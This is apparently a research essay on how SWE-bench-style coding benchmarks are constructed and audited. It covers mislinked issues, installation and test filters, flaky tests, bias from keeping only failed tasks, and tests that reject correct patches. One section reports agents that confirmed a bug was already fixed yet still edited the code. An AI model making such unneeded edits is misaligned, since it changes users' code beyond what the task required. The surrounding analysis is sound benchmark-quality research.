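The removal also changed the rank of 84 of the 131 agents, including nine of the top ten positions. Most moved only one or two places, and the largest moves were five places up and four down. Removing any 68 tasks would reorder agents with nearly equal scores, so a comparison with many random removals of 68 tasks is needed to show how much of the reordering comes from misalignment.

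### A link to the wrong issue

In the SWE-Gym task `dvc-4872`, the pull request fixes issue #4504 but was accidentally linked to issue #4796. A model that follows the problem statement exactly is therefore working on a different problem from the one the tests check.

Running the tests can't reveal that a pull request is paired with the wrong issue, because the patch and the tests still match each other and the test run doesn't use the problem statement. Someone has to compare the text of the issue with the code to find the mistake.

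Wang and colleagues built a system of language model agents, also called PAIChecker, to make this comparison. One agent compares the issue with its discussion, another looks for work outside the issue's scope, and a third searches GitHub for earlier or later pull requests on the same problem. A coordinator then drops labels that the evidence doesn't support and can report a mismatch outside the five patterns. Another agent then checks the remaining labels against the code. On `dvc-4872`, two simpler methods using the same model described the pull request as "entirely unrelated" to the issue, yet both labelled it scope creep. PAIChecker's coordinator removed that label and recorded a different kind of mismatch.

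PAIChecker's best accuracy at telling aligned from misaligned tasks was 92.12% on SWE-Gym and 91.67% on Multilingual, where labelling every task aligned would already be 75.7% accurate. In its best run on Multilingual, PAIChecker flagged 86 of the 300 tasks, of which 67 were misaligned and 19 were sound. Deleting all 86 would leave 214 tasks, six of them misaligned, and reduce the misalignment rate from 24.3% to 2.8%. Losing 19 sound tasks seems acceptable, especially as a person could check the 86 and restore the sound ones.

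The system also flagged 78 of 200 recent pull requests on GitHub. Developers answered 17 of the 78 reports and confirmed 16, but they may be more likely to reply to a report that is obviously right.

### Requiring one issue per pull request

A simpler precaution is to keep only one-to-one pairs. For SIExBench, Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs in which exactly one merged pull request resolved the issue and that pull request resolved no other issue. They also checked each link against GitHub's cross-reference events, which GitHub records when one issue or pull request refers to another.

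This rule would exclude `sympy-18199` and many of the other tasks in which a pull request resolves several issues but the statement describes only one. Such tasks account for 12 of the 22 scope creep labels in Verified. The rule can also remove defective and follow-up pull requests if both the first fix and the later one are linked to the issue. If the later fix has no link, the issue and the first fix will look like a clean match.

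The rule doesn't help with vague issues or with extra features that no issue describes. It could also let `dvc-4872` through, because that pull request can appear to have exactly one issue, and GitHub may record an accidental link the same way as a deliberate one.

A script that rejects pull requests with more than one issue number would exclude sound tasks such as `mypy-11632` and `pandas-54451`. The pull request behind `mypy-11632` lists four issues as fixed, but they are duplicate reports of one bug. The one behind `pandas-54451` refers to both #54617 and #54167 because someone mistyped a number.

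More importantly, the rule excludes work that developers do in stages. *LinkRank* (2026), a study of how to match issues with commits, includes issues with up to seven linked commits because fixes often take more than one. Several commits can belong to a single pull request, so its data don't show how many issues the one-to-one rule would remove. Zhang and colleagues don't report this either. Their published count starts at 157,730 pairs, and the next stage removed pairs only for failing a rule about which files they changed. A benchmark built this way probably favours small, self-contained problems in projects with tidy records.

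Keeping every linked issue avoids this loss, but researchers must then decide how to use them. *GREPO* (2026), a benchmark for finding the code responsible for a bug, lets researchers join the issue texts or treat each issue as a separate example. Joining them would have repaired `sympy-18199`, while treating them separately would have produced three unfair tasks if each had kept the full set of tests.

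### Doing without an issue

Deng and colleagues built SWE-Bench Pro from pairs of consecutive commits in which the newer one resolves a problem, without requiring a linked issue. The older commit is the model's starting point, and the difference between the two supplies the gold patch and the test patch. People wrote the problem statement from whatever commit messages, pull requests and issue discussions were available. They added a list of requirements based on the gold patch and the tests and, where necessary, the names of functions that the tests call.

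This method lets a builder use fixes that nobody linked to an issue, and correct a mismatch instead of discarding the task. For `sympy-18199`, the requirements would mention composite numbers. But the method takes labour, and the person describing the problem has seen the fix. A user reporting a bug usually knows only what went wrong, whereas these descriptions also settle questions that a developer would normally have to investigate. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their main results measure how well models implement a change given detailed instructions, not how well they resolve ambiguity.

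Other builders have a language model write the problem statement. *BeyondSWE* (2026) rewrites pull request descriptions in the style of issues for three of its four task types, because the originals may describe the fix. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) gives the model the patch and the original description and asks it to describe the problem and the required behaviour. The prompt forbids file names, code snippets and function names to avoid revealing the solution, but it also requests one or two sentences on the root cause, which the person reporting a bug often doesn't know. The ban on names can also cause false rejections when the tests call a function that the pull request introduced, unless the builder supplies its name separately, as Deng and colleagues do.

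## Filtering by attributes and by test runs

A correctly linked issue and pull request may still be unusable as a task, for example because the pull request contains no tests or the project no longer installs. Builders remove such cases in two rounds. An attribute filter keeps or drops a pull request based on its recorded properties, such as whether maintainers merged it, without running any code. An execution filter runs the tests and uses the results. In SWE-bench, the two rounds removed 97.5% of the pull requests, so they largely determine what kinds of work the benchmark contains.

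### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues counted what remained after each round:

| Repository | Pull requests | After attribute filters | After execution filters | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 | 5.0% |
| Sphinx | 4,931 | 645 | 187 | 3.8% |
| SymPy | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 | 3.2% |
| xarray | 3,416 | 812 | 110 | 3.2% |
| pytest | 5,147 | 750 | 119 | 2.3% |
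| seaborn | 1,004 | 203 | 22 | 2.2% |
| Requests | 2,344 | 84 | 44 | 1.9% |
| scikit-learn | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 | 1.5% |
| Pylint | 3,848 | 787 | 57 | 1.5% |
| Matplotlib | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 | 1.1% |
| Astropy | 9,469 | 1,016 | 95 | 1.0% |
| Flask | 2,434 | 107 | 11 | 0.5% |
| Total | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 | 2.5% |

The attribute filters kept 12.2% of the pull requests, and the execution filters kept 20.1% of those. Django's pull requests became tasks at about eleven times the rate of Flask's. Matplotlib started with almost as many pull requests as Django but ended with less than a quarter as many tasks. If every repository had kept the average 2.5%, Django would supply 18% of SWE-bench instead of 37%. The filters therefore account for about half of Django's share.

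Repositories also lost their pull requests at different stages. Pylint kept 20% in the first round, but only 7% of those remained after the test runs. The Requests library kept under 4% in the first round, and 52% of those remained after the test runs. Jimenez and colleagues don't explain the differences, but contributors to Requests may rarely name an issue or add a test, and old versions of Pylint may be hard to install.

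### The six rules

| Rule | What it is meant to ensure | Work it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers merged the pull request | The project accepted the solution | Rejected and abandoned proposals, and accepted ones that GitHub doesn't record as merged |
| It resolves an issue | A problem statement exists | Tidying, upkeep and fixes for which nobody opened an issue |
| It changes a file with a word like "test" in its path | A grader exists | Fixes without tests, and most changes to documentation |
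| The project installs and its tests run | Failures come from the code, not the setup | Code with obsolete or awkward dependencies |
| At least one test is fail-to-pass | The tests detect the requested change | Speed improvements, reorganised code, and fixes whose tests already passed |
| The first test run shows no import or attribute errors | Solvers need not guess names | New features whose tests call new functions |

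The first three are attribute filters and the rest are execution filters.

The rule about test files checks only names, so a pull request that just reformats an old test satisfies it, though the fail-to-pass rule will usually remove that pull request later. *SWE-rebench V2* searches paths for "test" in upper or lower case, or for "e2e" (end to end). As published, the search pattern would also match a source file called `latest.py`, and any part of the fix in that file would end up in the test patch. Some languages let programmers put tests in the same file as the code they check. Splitting by file then leaves those tests in the gold patch, so the pipeline uses a language model to flag such tasks.

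Attribute filters take little compute, so builders also use them to avoid compute-heavy steps such as installing projects. For languages with plenty of projects, such as Python and Java, SWE-rebench V2 requires a repository to have at least 25 stars and 15 closed issues. This leaves only about 20% of the repositories to install but keeps roughly 80% of the tasks. For rarer languages, it requires only 10 stars and one closed issue. About 580,000 candidates pass, and 32,079 of them, in 20 languages, become finished tasks. *MEnvAgent* (2026) describes another such filter: a language model scores the quality of each issue, and candidates scoring below 5 drop out before installation.

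The original SWE-rebench started with about 450,000 pull requests already linked to issues. Badertdinov and colleagues first filtered these by attributes, requiring, for example, that each change between 1 and 15 files, which left 153,400. They then ran tests and kept 21,336 of those (14%), compared with 20% at the same step in SWE-bench, where people had prepared the environments by hand.

### Getting old code to run

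To run the tests from the base commit, a builder needs the right version of the programming language, the right libraries, and the commands that install and test the project. Many projects list libraries without specifying versions, so the installer fetches the newest releases, which may not work with code written years earlier. When they don't, tests fail for reasons unrelated to the issue.

Jimenez and colleagues built one environment by hand for each release version of each project. They found that a separate environment for every task would be most reliable but too laborious, and that a single environment for a whole repository would usually fail on its older versions. They dropped any candidate that they could not install, patch and test, which generally removed half of them. If half of all candidates were removed this way, this step removed about 5,700, and the rules on fail-to-pass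 tests and import errors removed about 3,400 more.

Setting up environments by hand limits how far a benchmark can grow. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He et al., 2025) notes that the environments for SWE-Gym took more than 200 hours of manual effort. The paper's own benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, uses an agent called RepoLaunch to set up its environments. RepoLaunch works inside a container, an isolated system that anyone can copy and restart in the same state. It reads the project's instructions, tries installation commands and responds to the errors until the tests pass. A second agent checks the result. Requests from the installer go through a server that hides every library version released after the base commit, so that the installer doesn't fetch incompatible ones.

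In SWE-rebench, a language model read files such as the project's README and wrote up to three installation recipes, which a script then ran. If a recipe failed, the model revised it using the error log. When one succeeded, the system recorded the exact version of every library so that later rebuilds would match. Badertdinov and colleagues also tried an interactive agent that operated the machine itself, which occasionally did better but used far more compute. Version 2 uses an interactive agent to work out the procedure once per repository, on the most recent task, and reuses that procedure for older tasks. I expect this to favour recent tasks, since installation procedures change over a project's life.

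SWE-Factory divides the job among four agents. One gathers setup information, another writes the installation file, a third writes the test script, and the last runs everything with the gold patch and sends errors back to the agent responsible. With the small model GPT-4.1 mini, the system reported success on 384 of 671 issues, at an average cost of 4.5 cents. Guo and colleagues found that only 269 of these were valid tasks. Most of the difference probably arises because the last agent checks whether the tests pass with the gold patch, but not whether they fail without it.

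An environment can also appear to work when part of the test suite is missing. If a library is absent, a whole test file may fail to load, and its tests never enter the list of pass-to-pass tests. A model could then break the features they cover without losing credit. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) guards against this by fixing in advance how many tests a working installation should find in each of 200 repositories. A check on the share of passing tests is weaker because it leaves out tests that never ran. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev, 2025) uses such a check, accepting an installation if at least 95% of tests pass.

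Other automated benchmarks share SWE-rebench's bias towards projects that are easy to install. Vergopoulos and colleagues found suitable pull requests in 2,377 Python repositories, and their system could set up 514 of those repositories. *SWE-Bench++*, by Wang, Ramalho and colleagues (2025), reports success rates of 41% for candidates in Python and Go, 27% in Java, 19% in Rust and 9.5% in C. Nobody knows how models would do on the projects that failed, because their solutions can't be graded without a working environment. Builders could find out by setting up a random sample of the failed projects by hand and comparing models' scores on them with their scores on the rest.

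### When the tests need a name that doesn't exist yet

Python raises an ImportError when code tries to import something that another file doesn't contain, and an AttributeError when code tries to use a function or value that an object doesn't have. Either error in the first test run can mean that the tests depend on a name the contributor invented.

Guo and colleagues found a clear case in `attrs-830`, from a library that helps programmers write Python classes. The pull request adds a function called `to_bool`, and the new tests import it by that name. On the old code, the import fails and the test program crashes before any test runs. With the gold patch, all 21 tests pass. A model that wrote an equally good function called `to_boolean` would fail all 21, including any that don't test this function.

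Jimenez and colleagues therefore discard every task with one of these errors in the first run. Guo and colleagues recommend excluding tasks whose tests can't run at all before the patch. Their own automatic check can't detect such tasks, because it uses only the exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. Exit codes agreed with a manual reading of the logs in all 2,085 runs compared, but a crash and a failed test both count as failure. Of 778 results the check classed as fail-to-pass, 60 were crashes of this kind. SWE-bench-Live also counts an error as a failure, so a task like `attrs-830` could pass its filter.

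The SWE-bench rule removes some valid tasks and misses others it should remove. Taken literally, it removes any task in which the reported bug is itself an AttributeError, since a good test for that bug will trigger the error. Badertdinov and colleagues point out that SWE-bench ran some projects' tests with a setting that hides error details, so the log may not show an import error. They turned the details on and recorded the errors with each task so that users could decide whether to exclude it. Their own 294-task benchmark excludes tasks with these errors.

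The rule's main drawback is that it excludes new features. A test for a new function has to call that function, which doesn't exist at the base commit. In compiled languages, where the computer must translate the whole program before running it, one such call can break the build and prevent every test from running.

Wang, Ramalho and colleagues recover these tasks by comparing three states of the repository:

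- Base: the code just before the pull request.
- Before: the base plus the changes to test files.
- After: the base plus the whole pull request.

If the "before" state builds, fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests have their usual meaning. If it doesn't build because it lacks something the pull request introduces, the pipeline treats the task as a feature request, and the fail-to-pass tests are the newly added ones that pass in the "after" state. The base state helps to rule out a faulty installation, because if the project builds there and breaks only when the new tests are added, the tests are the cause.

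In a sample of 488 SWE-Bench++ tasks, 38.5% of the issues were feature requests, compared with about 9% in SWE-bench. Some of that difference may come from the choice of repositories. Tests for the recovered tasks can still rely on details that the issue omits, and in those cases the pipeline adds the necessary function names and inputs to the problem statement. This reveals part of the design, but it seems better than discarding the tasks, because adding features is a large part of a programmer's work and teams often agree on names before writing the code.

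### Tests that don't always give the same result

A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next without any change to the code. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) lists common causes: reliance on outside services, checks that depend on the time, randomly generated data, and parallel operations that finish in a different order. A flaky test can make a task look valid when the gold patch has no effect on that test, or it can fail a correct solution by chance.

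SWE-bench ran each candidate's tests once before and once after applying the gold patch. A test that fails half the time regardless of the code has a 25% chance of failing the first run and passing the second, and so looking fail-to-pass. SWE-rebench V2 repeats the procedure three times and keeps only tasks whose results don't change. The same test would then have to fail before the patch and pass after it all three times, which has a 1.6% chance of happening.

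Three runs are much less effective against rare failures. If a test fails on correct code with probability q, it passes k runs in a row with probability

(1 − q)^k

A test that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three runs in a row. Detecting it with 95% probability would take 59 runs. Researchers who study flaky tests use far more runs than that. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) reports that the FlakeFlagger dataset came from running each project's tests 10,000 times. If a test that fails 5% of the time goes undetected, each correct solution has a 5% chance of being wrongly rejected. That adds noise and slightly lowers the highest achievable score, but it shouldn't favour one model over another.

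Running a test many times on one computer may not be enough to show whether it is flaky. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) re-examined 137 tests that an earlier large study had labelled flaky. On different hardware, only 62 of them gave inconsistent results, and 61 passed every one of up to 100 runs. A test could also be stable on the benchmark builder's machine and flaky on a user's. Users can check for this by running the gold patches first, because if any fail, there is a problem with the tests or the setup.

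Builders also differ in what they discard when a test is flaky. SWE-Milestone drops only that test, while SWE-rebench V2, which runs the project's full test suite, drops the whole task. If a project has ten independent tests that each fail 5% of the time, all ten pass three runs with probability 0.95^30, or 21%, so dropping whole tasks would remove nearly 80% of the project's otherwise valid tasks. Dropping only the unstable tests would keep most of them, provided that a fail-to-pass test remains.

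### Limits on text and patch size

Some filters aim at tasks of a certain kind. The SWE-bench page on Lite, the 300-task subset, gives these rules:

- The problem statement has at least 40 words.
- It contains no images, web links, commit identifiers or references to other issues and pull requests.
- The gold patch edits one file, in at most three separate blocks of lines, and creates or removes no files.
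- No test checks the wording of an error message.

The rules on links and images make it more likely that the solver has everything the reporter supplied. The minimum word count is a weaker proxy for clarity. OpenAI's reviewers gave the very short `kernS` report the top rating for clarity, yet it could easily fall below the minimum.

SWE-Bench Pro selects for larger changes. Deng and colleagues objected that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two changed lines, and they required at least ten, spread over several files. Their average gold patch changes 107 lines in 4.1 files. No task can meet the rules of both SWE-bench Lite and Pro, because Lite allows changes to only one file and Pro requires more than one. If a model scores lower on Pro, the larger changes could account for some of the drop, as could the different repositories and languages.

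The 294 tasks in the SWE-rebench benchmark fall between these extremes. Their patches contain at most three files and 500 words, and their problem statements are 16 to 1,000 words long. The tasks come only from 2025 issues, to guard against memorisation. Badertdinov and colleagues chose the size limits partly to keep the tasks manageable for the models of the time, so such limits quickly become outdated as models improve.

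All these limits measure how much one contributor wrote in the gold patch, not how much the problem required. Renaming a parameter in ten files is easy, while a one-line fix can take a day to find. A minimum size may also favour pull requests that bundle unrelated changes with the fix, increasing scope creep unless the builders rewrite the problem statements, as Pro's builders did.

### Issues that need no change

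Every issue that passes these filters ended in a merged code change with a test. Duplicates, misunderstandings, requests that maintainers refused and bugs that someone had already fixed never become tasks, so leaving the code unchanged is never the right answer, and a model is never penalised for always editing the code.

Maintainers receive many bug reports that need no code change. Gloaguen and colleagues cite Cavalcanti and colleagues (2013), who found that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of bug reports. To test how agents handle outdated reports, they took 200 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applied the gold patch before the agent started. The agent received the original issue, a working environment and the project's history, in which the latest commit was the fix. It succeeded if it left the program's code unchanged, though it could edit tests, comments and documentation.

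The five models they tested made unnecessary edits in 35% to 65% of cases. Some never tried to reproduce the bug, and others discovered that it was gone and changed the code anyway. The instructions made a large difference, as these shares of tasks correctly left alone show:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
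| Reproduce the issue, then address it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason had no significant effect. The last instruction helped both models without reducing their success on ordinary tasks, but it made them more likely to leave a partly fixed bug alone. The researchers tested this on 150 tasks by first applying a faulty patch from a weaker model, GPT-5 nano. Given only the issue, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the last instruction, the figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

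Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the models learned to act because their training consists mostly of tasks that require a change. They did not test this by training a model on a different mix. Their measure is also strict, since it treats a harmless extra safety check the same as a damaging edit. Newer models may do better, but an ordinary resolve rate doesn't measure this. Benchmark builders would need little work to add cases that require no change, because every existing task already has an environment and a gold patch that can be applied in advance.

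### Keeping only the tasks that a model failed

As scores rise, benchmark builders may want to keep only hard tasks. Selecting the tasks that a strong model fails is an easy way to find them, but it makes comparisons with that model unfair.

Suppose models A and B each resolve 50 of 100 tasks, and 20 of those are the same. The models are equally good. A builder who keeps only the 50 tasks that A failed has removed all of A's successes but only 20 of B's. On the new benchmark, A scores 0 and B scores 30 out of 50, or 60%. If the builder had used B to choose the tasks, the result would be the reverse. In general, if each model resolves a share s of the tasks and both resolve a share b, then B's score on the tasks A failed is

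(s − b) / (1 − s)

If the overlap is only what chance would produce, b is s², so B keeps its original score s, while A still drops to 0.

Early SWE-bench results show how much the choice of model used for filtering could matter. When Jimenez and colleagues gave models the files that needed editing, Claude 2 resolved 110 tasks and SWE-Llama 13b resolved 91. Claude 2 also resolved about 38 (42%) of SWE-Llama's 91. Keeping only the tasks Claude 2 failed would leave 2,184, on which Claude 2 would score 0 and SWE-Llama 2.4%. Keeping only the tasks SWE-Llama failed would leave 2,203, on which Claude 2 would score 3.3% and SWE-Llama 0.

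Model A would probably score above zero on a second run, because agents don't solve the same tasks every time. On SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025, GPT-4.1 resolved 31.1% in an average run but 44.4% at least once in five runs. So of the tasks it failed in a given run, it solved an average of 19% in at least one of the other four. A filter based on one failed run therefore keeps some tasks that the model failed by chance as well as difficult ones, and A's higher score on a second run would not be real progress.

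Checking only the failures for defects causes a related bias. Wang, Ramalho and colleagues inspect tasks that leading models failed and remove those with a faulty environment or an unclear statement. This can correct false rejections, but it keeps any task that the models passed because its tests were too weak. It also helps the inspected models most, since another model may fail unfair tasks that the inspected models happened to pass. Builders can reduce both problems by also inspecting a random sample of successes and by using models that they leave off the leaderboard to choose hard tasks.

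## Tests that reject correct solutions

The execution filters show that the gold patch passes the tests, but they don't run the tests on other correct solutions. A task can therefore pass every filter even if its tests would reject all of those solutions.

Contributors who write tests for a pull request have no reason to allow for other solutions. They write each test to show the maintainers that a particular fix works and to stop later changes from breaking it. The test can safely call a function whose name the contributor has just invented, because the same pull request adds that function. The test becomes unfair only when a benchmark builder uses it to grade someone who has never seen that name. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, argues that this kind of grading rewards agents for resembling the original solution, when the aim should be to let them improve on it.

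Hidden tests can be fair. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden test cases from hidden requirements. If a specification says that a program must read JSON and CSV, the tests may use a JSON file that the solver has never seen, but they should not require YAML, which the specification does not mention. If the specification says only that the program must log an error, the tests should not require one exact wording.

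In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) pose a question that applies to any task: if several competent developers who work in the repository each wrote a correct solution after reading the problem statement, but without seeing the tests or the original fix, would all of their solutions pass the fail-to-pass tests?

Let C be the set of correct solutions that such developers could reasonably write, and A the set of patches that the tests accept. False rejections are the patches in C but not in A, and a task has none only if

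C ⊆ A

Running the tests on the gold patch checks them against at most one member of C. It may not check even one, because a gold patch that does more than the issue describes is outside C, since a developer wouldn't write it from the issue alone. Aggarwal and Hu also exclude contrived fixes and fixes that handle only the exact example in the issue. A test may therefore use inputs that the issue doesn't mention, as long as the same bug affects them.

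### Strict tests, unstated behaviour and misleading statements

An overly strict test accepts only one of several correct implementations. In `django-16667`, a form field for choosing dates crashed when given an enormous year. The issue says only that it should not crash, but the test requires the field to return exactly the string `0-0-0`. Aggarwal and Hu point out that a fix could instead return the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, but that fix would fail the test.

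Other tests check behaviour that the statement does not mention. `django-13794` concerns a template filter that returned an empty string when joining ordinary text to a "lazy" string, which Django evaluates only when needed. One of the tests adds two lazy integers with `+`, but a solver repairing the filter has no reason to change how lazy integers behave. The two issues missing from the statement of `sympy-18199` cause the same kind of failure.

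A misleading statement leads the solver to make the wrong change. The wrongly linked `dvc-4872` is an extreme case, because its statement describes a different bug from the one the tests check.

OpenAI changed its names for these faults between its two audits of 2026. In February, it called overly strict tests "narrow" and tests of unstated behaviour "wide". In July, it called the first fault "overly strict tests" and counted requirements that the solver could not reasonably infer under "underspecified prompts", which places the second fault in the task statement instead of the test. Since a missing function name could count as either fault, a change in one category's share between the audits may reflect only a change in how reviewers sorted the tasks.

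Tasks with underspecified statements often also have tests that might reject valid solutions. In 2024, developers reviewed a random sample of the original SWE-bench for OpenAI and flagged 38.3% of tasks for underspecified statements and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The review removed 68.3% of tasks, so at least 31.1% must have been flagged for both, which is about four fifths of the tasks with underspecified statements.

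### An exact warning message

The task `scikit-learn-14520` comes from a machine learning library whose `TfidfVectorizer` class turns documents into numbers based on the words they contain. A user noticed that one of the class's methods accepts a `copy` parameter but ignores it and always uses `copy=False`. The issue ends with the user asking, "Is there anything I am missing?"

A solver first has to decide whether the unused `copy` parameter is a bug. If it is, the obvious fix is to make the parameter work. The project decided to phase it out instead, so the test calls the method with `copy=True` and checks for a `DeprecationWarning`, which tells Python users that a feature will be removed. The warning must include the words "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22", followed by a second sentence about what will happen in version 0.24. Contributors agreed on this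 wording in the pull request discussion, which the solver can't see. OpenAI considered the task nearly impossible.

To be fair, the test would have to accept any deprecation warning, and the statement would have to include the project's plan to remove the parameter. If only the test changed, a solver who guessed the plan could pass with different wording, but one who made the parameter work would still fail.

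### A function name that only the tests mention

Pylint, which checks Python code for mistakes, includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. In `pylint-4551`, a user reports that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about the kind of value a variable should hold. For the parameter `a: str = None`, the user wants the diagram to show `a : String`.

The gold patch adds a function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name. The issue doesn't mention this name, and a solver can fix the diagrams without creating such a function. The test file then can't load, as in `attrs-830`, so the solver fails every test in the file, including any unrelated to type hints. OpenAI found that many valid solutions failed this way.

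Jimenez and colleagues' filter against invented names should have removed this task, and nobody has established why it didn't. Badertdinov and colleagues noticed that SWE-bench tested some projects with error details hidden. If Pylint was one of them, the ImportError may have been missing from the log. Repeating the first test run for all 2,294 tasks with the details visible would test this explanation and reveal any similar tasks that the filter missed.

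Even with complete logs, the filter would miss some invented names. It searches for ImportError and AttributeError, but Python raises a TypeError when code calls a function with a parameter the function doesn't accept. The tests for `django-14725` need a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the statement doesn't explicitly request. A solver who gives the parameter another name will fail, and the filter won't flag the task.

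### What the February 2026 audit found

Over six months, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

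OpenAI published its results as percentages of the 138 tasks, which correspond to these counts:

| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour missing from the statement | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

If the reviewers were right, these 82 tasks mean that at least 16.4% of Verified is flawed. The 59.4% is not an estimate for all 500 tasks, because OpenAI audited tasks that o3 struggled with, and unfair tests cause failures. Suppose 100 of the 500 tasks were flawed, and o3 struggled with 82 of those and 56 of the 400 sound ones. An audit of the tasks it struggled with would then find flaws in 82 of 138, or 59.4%, even though only 20% of the benchmark was flawed.

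The 82 flawed tasks don't set a firm ceiling on scores. If they were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and 80.9% would be close to perfect. But o3 may have solved some of them in a few of its 64 runs. A model can sometimes guess the detail that the tests require, and OpenAI's probes suggest that it may also have memorised it. Part of the difference between two high scores may therefore come from guessing or memorisation.

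### Estimating the rate for whole benchmarks

Aggarwal and Hu looked for unfair tests without selecting tasks by failure. They had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's statement and tests and give it a score:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The tests check what the statement describes, almost word for word |
| 2 | The tests add only what a careful reader would infer |
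| 3 | The tests accept one visible choice among several valid ones, such as an exact message |
| 4 | The tests depend on how the fix works inside, or on a name or part of the code that the statement doesn't point to |

The models saw neither the repository nor the gold patch. A task was flagged only if both models gave it a 3 or a 4.

Aggarwal and Hu tested this method's accuracy on tasks whose quality was known from earlier evidence. The models flagged 100 of 112 tasks that human audits had found too strict. But they also flagged 4 of 94 tasks that annotators had cleared and that at least 90% of the top agents had solved with different patches. Both groups consist of clear cases, so the method may be less accurate on borderline tasks. The models also can't detect when a convention elsewhere in the repository would settle a detail that the statement leaves open.

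Aggarwal and Hu flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). The Verified figure is high for a benchmark that had already been reviewed to remove such tasks, though it is consistent with the minimum of 16% from OpenAI's audit. The Pro figure is less certain because they had no Pro tasks that they knew to be sound, so they could not measure how often the models wrongly flag a sound task.

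The top 30 public submissions on Verified resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The average submission therefore failed about 81 flagged tasks and 46 others, so less than a quarter of the benchmark accounted for nearly two thirds of the failures. Flagged tasks tended to be harder, but at every level of difficulty, agents' resolution rate was more than 50 percentage points lower on flagged tasks than on the others.

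A strict test doesn't always reject correct solutions. The four sound tasks that the models flagged require particular choices, such as a fixed order for a list or the exact text of an error message, but nearly all the top agents made those choices.

### Regrading the rejected patches

Low scores on flagged tasks don't prove that the rejected patches were correct, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the flagged tests to remove requirements that the statement didn't specify. They accepted a rewritten test file only if at least one fail-to-pass test still failed on the old code, the gold patch passed, and patches that had resolved the original task still resolved it. They then reran 2,186 patches from the top 30 submissions. Each of these patches had failed some of the original fail-to-pass tests but no pass-to-pass tests.

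With the looser tests, 61% of these patches passed. A looser test will let more patches through even if the original was fair, so Aggarwal and Hu also made the model loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. In those tasks, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed, most of them from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu inspected some of these patches and found that, in four of the five tasks, they fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had covered, so loosening a sound test had mostly let wrong patches through.

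In another run, Claude Opus 5.5 did not see the earlier verdicts and could leave the tests unchanged. It left all 79 unflagged tasks unchanged and loosened the tests in 82 of the 108 flagged ones. After these changes, 49% of the patches that had failed on flagged tasks passed. This is weaker confirmation of the earlier verdicts than it looks, because Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two models that flagged the tasks.

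If every patch that passed the looser tests were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points. All but two would change rank, by up to ten places. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper bound because a patch may be wrong in the part that the looser test no longer checks. For example, one of the rewritten pylint tests accepts any absolute path that contains the word "pylint", including wrong ones such as `/tmp/pylint`.

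### Adding the missing requirements

Builders can also keep the tests and tell the solver what the tests require. SWE-Bench Pro does this by rewriting the problem statements and providing lists of requirements and descriptions of the interface (the names, inputs and outputs of the functions and classes involved).

The rewriting can be extensive. One commit message contained only a note that the commit let users import vCard 4.0 contacts. The new statement describes the failure, in which the program reads versions 2.1 and 3.0 but rejects 4.0, gives steps to reproduce it, and lists the contact details that the program should import.

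Deng and colleagues illustrate the requirements and the interface with a task from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every book. The solver has to add Google Books as a backup source of book information. One requirement is that the program must log a warning and skip a book if Google returns more than one result. Another is that the list `STAGED_SOURCES`, in `openlibrary/core/imports.py`, must include `"google_books"`. The interface section names functions such as `fetch_google_book` and gives the file, input and output of each. The requirement about `STAGED_SOURCES` leaves the solver almost nothing to decide, although Deng and colleagues say that requirements never include specific code.

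This approach would fix both of the cases above. For `pylint-4551`, the interface would name `get_annotation`. For `scikit-learn-14520`, the requirements would give the text of the warning, since Deng and colleagues add a requirement whenever a test checks for a specific log message. However, the scikit-learn task would then be little more than adding a warning with the supplied wording. The solver would no longer have to work out whether the ignored parameter was a bug and what to do about it.

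Deng and colleagues also tested models from autumn 2025 without the added requirements and interfaces. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Both models lost about two thirds of their successes, although the paper says agents should be able to solve each task from the problem statement alone.

Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to false rejections, saying that the models wrote more varied solutions with less guidance and the tests accepted only a narrow range. This is probably part of the reason, but the additions also specify which files to change and how to handle awkward cases, so they would raise scores even if the tests accepted every correct solution. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Developers could check a sample of the patches written without the additions to see how many the tests wrongly rejected.

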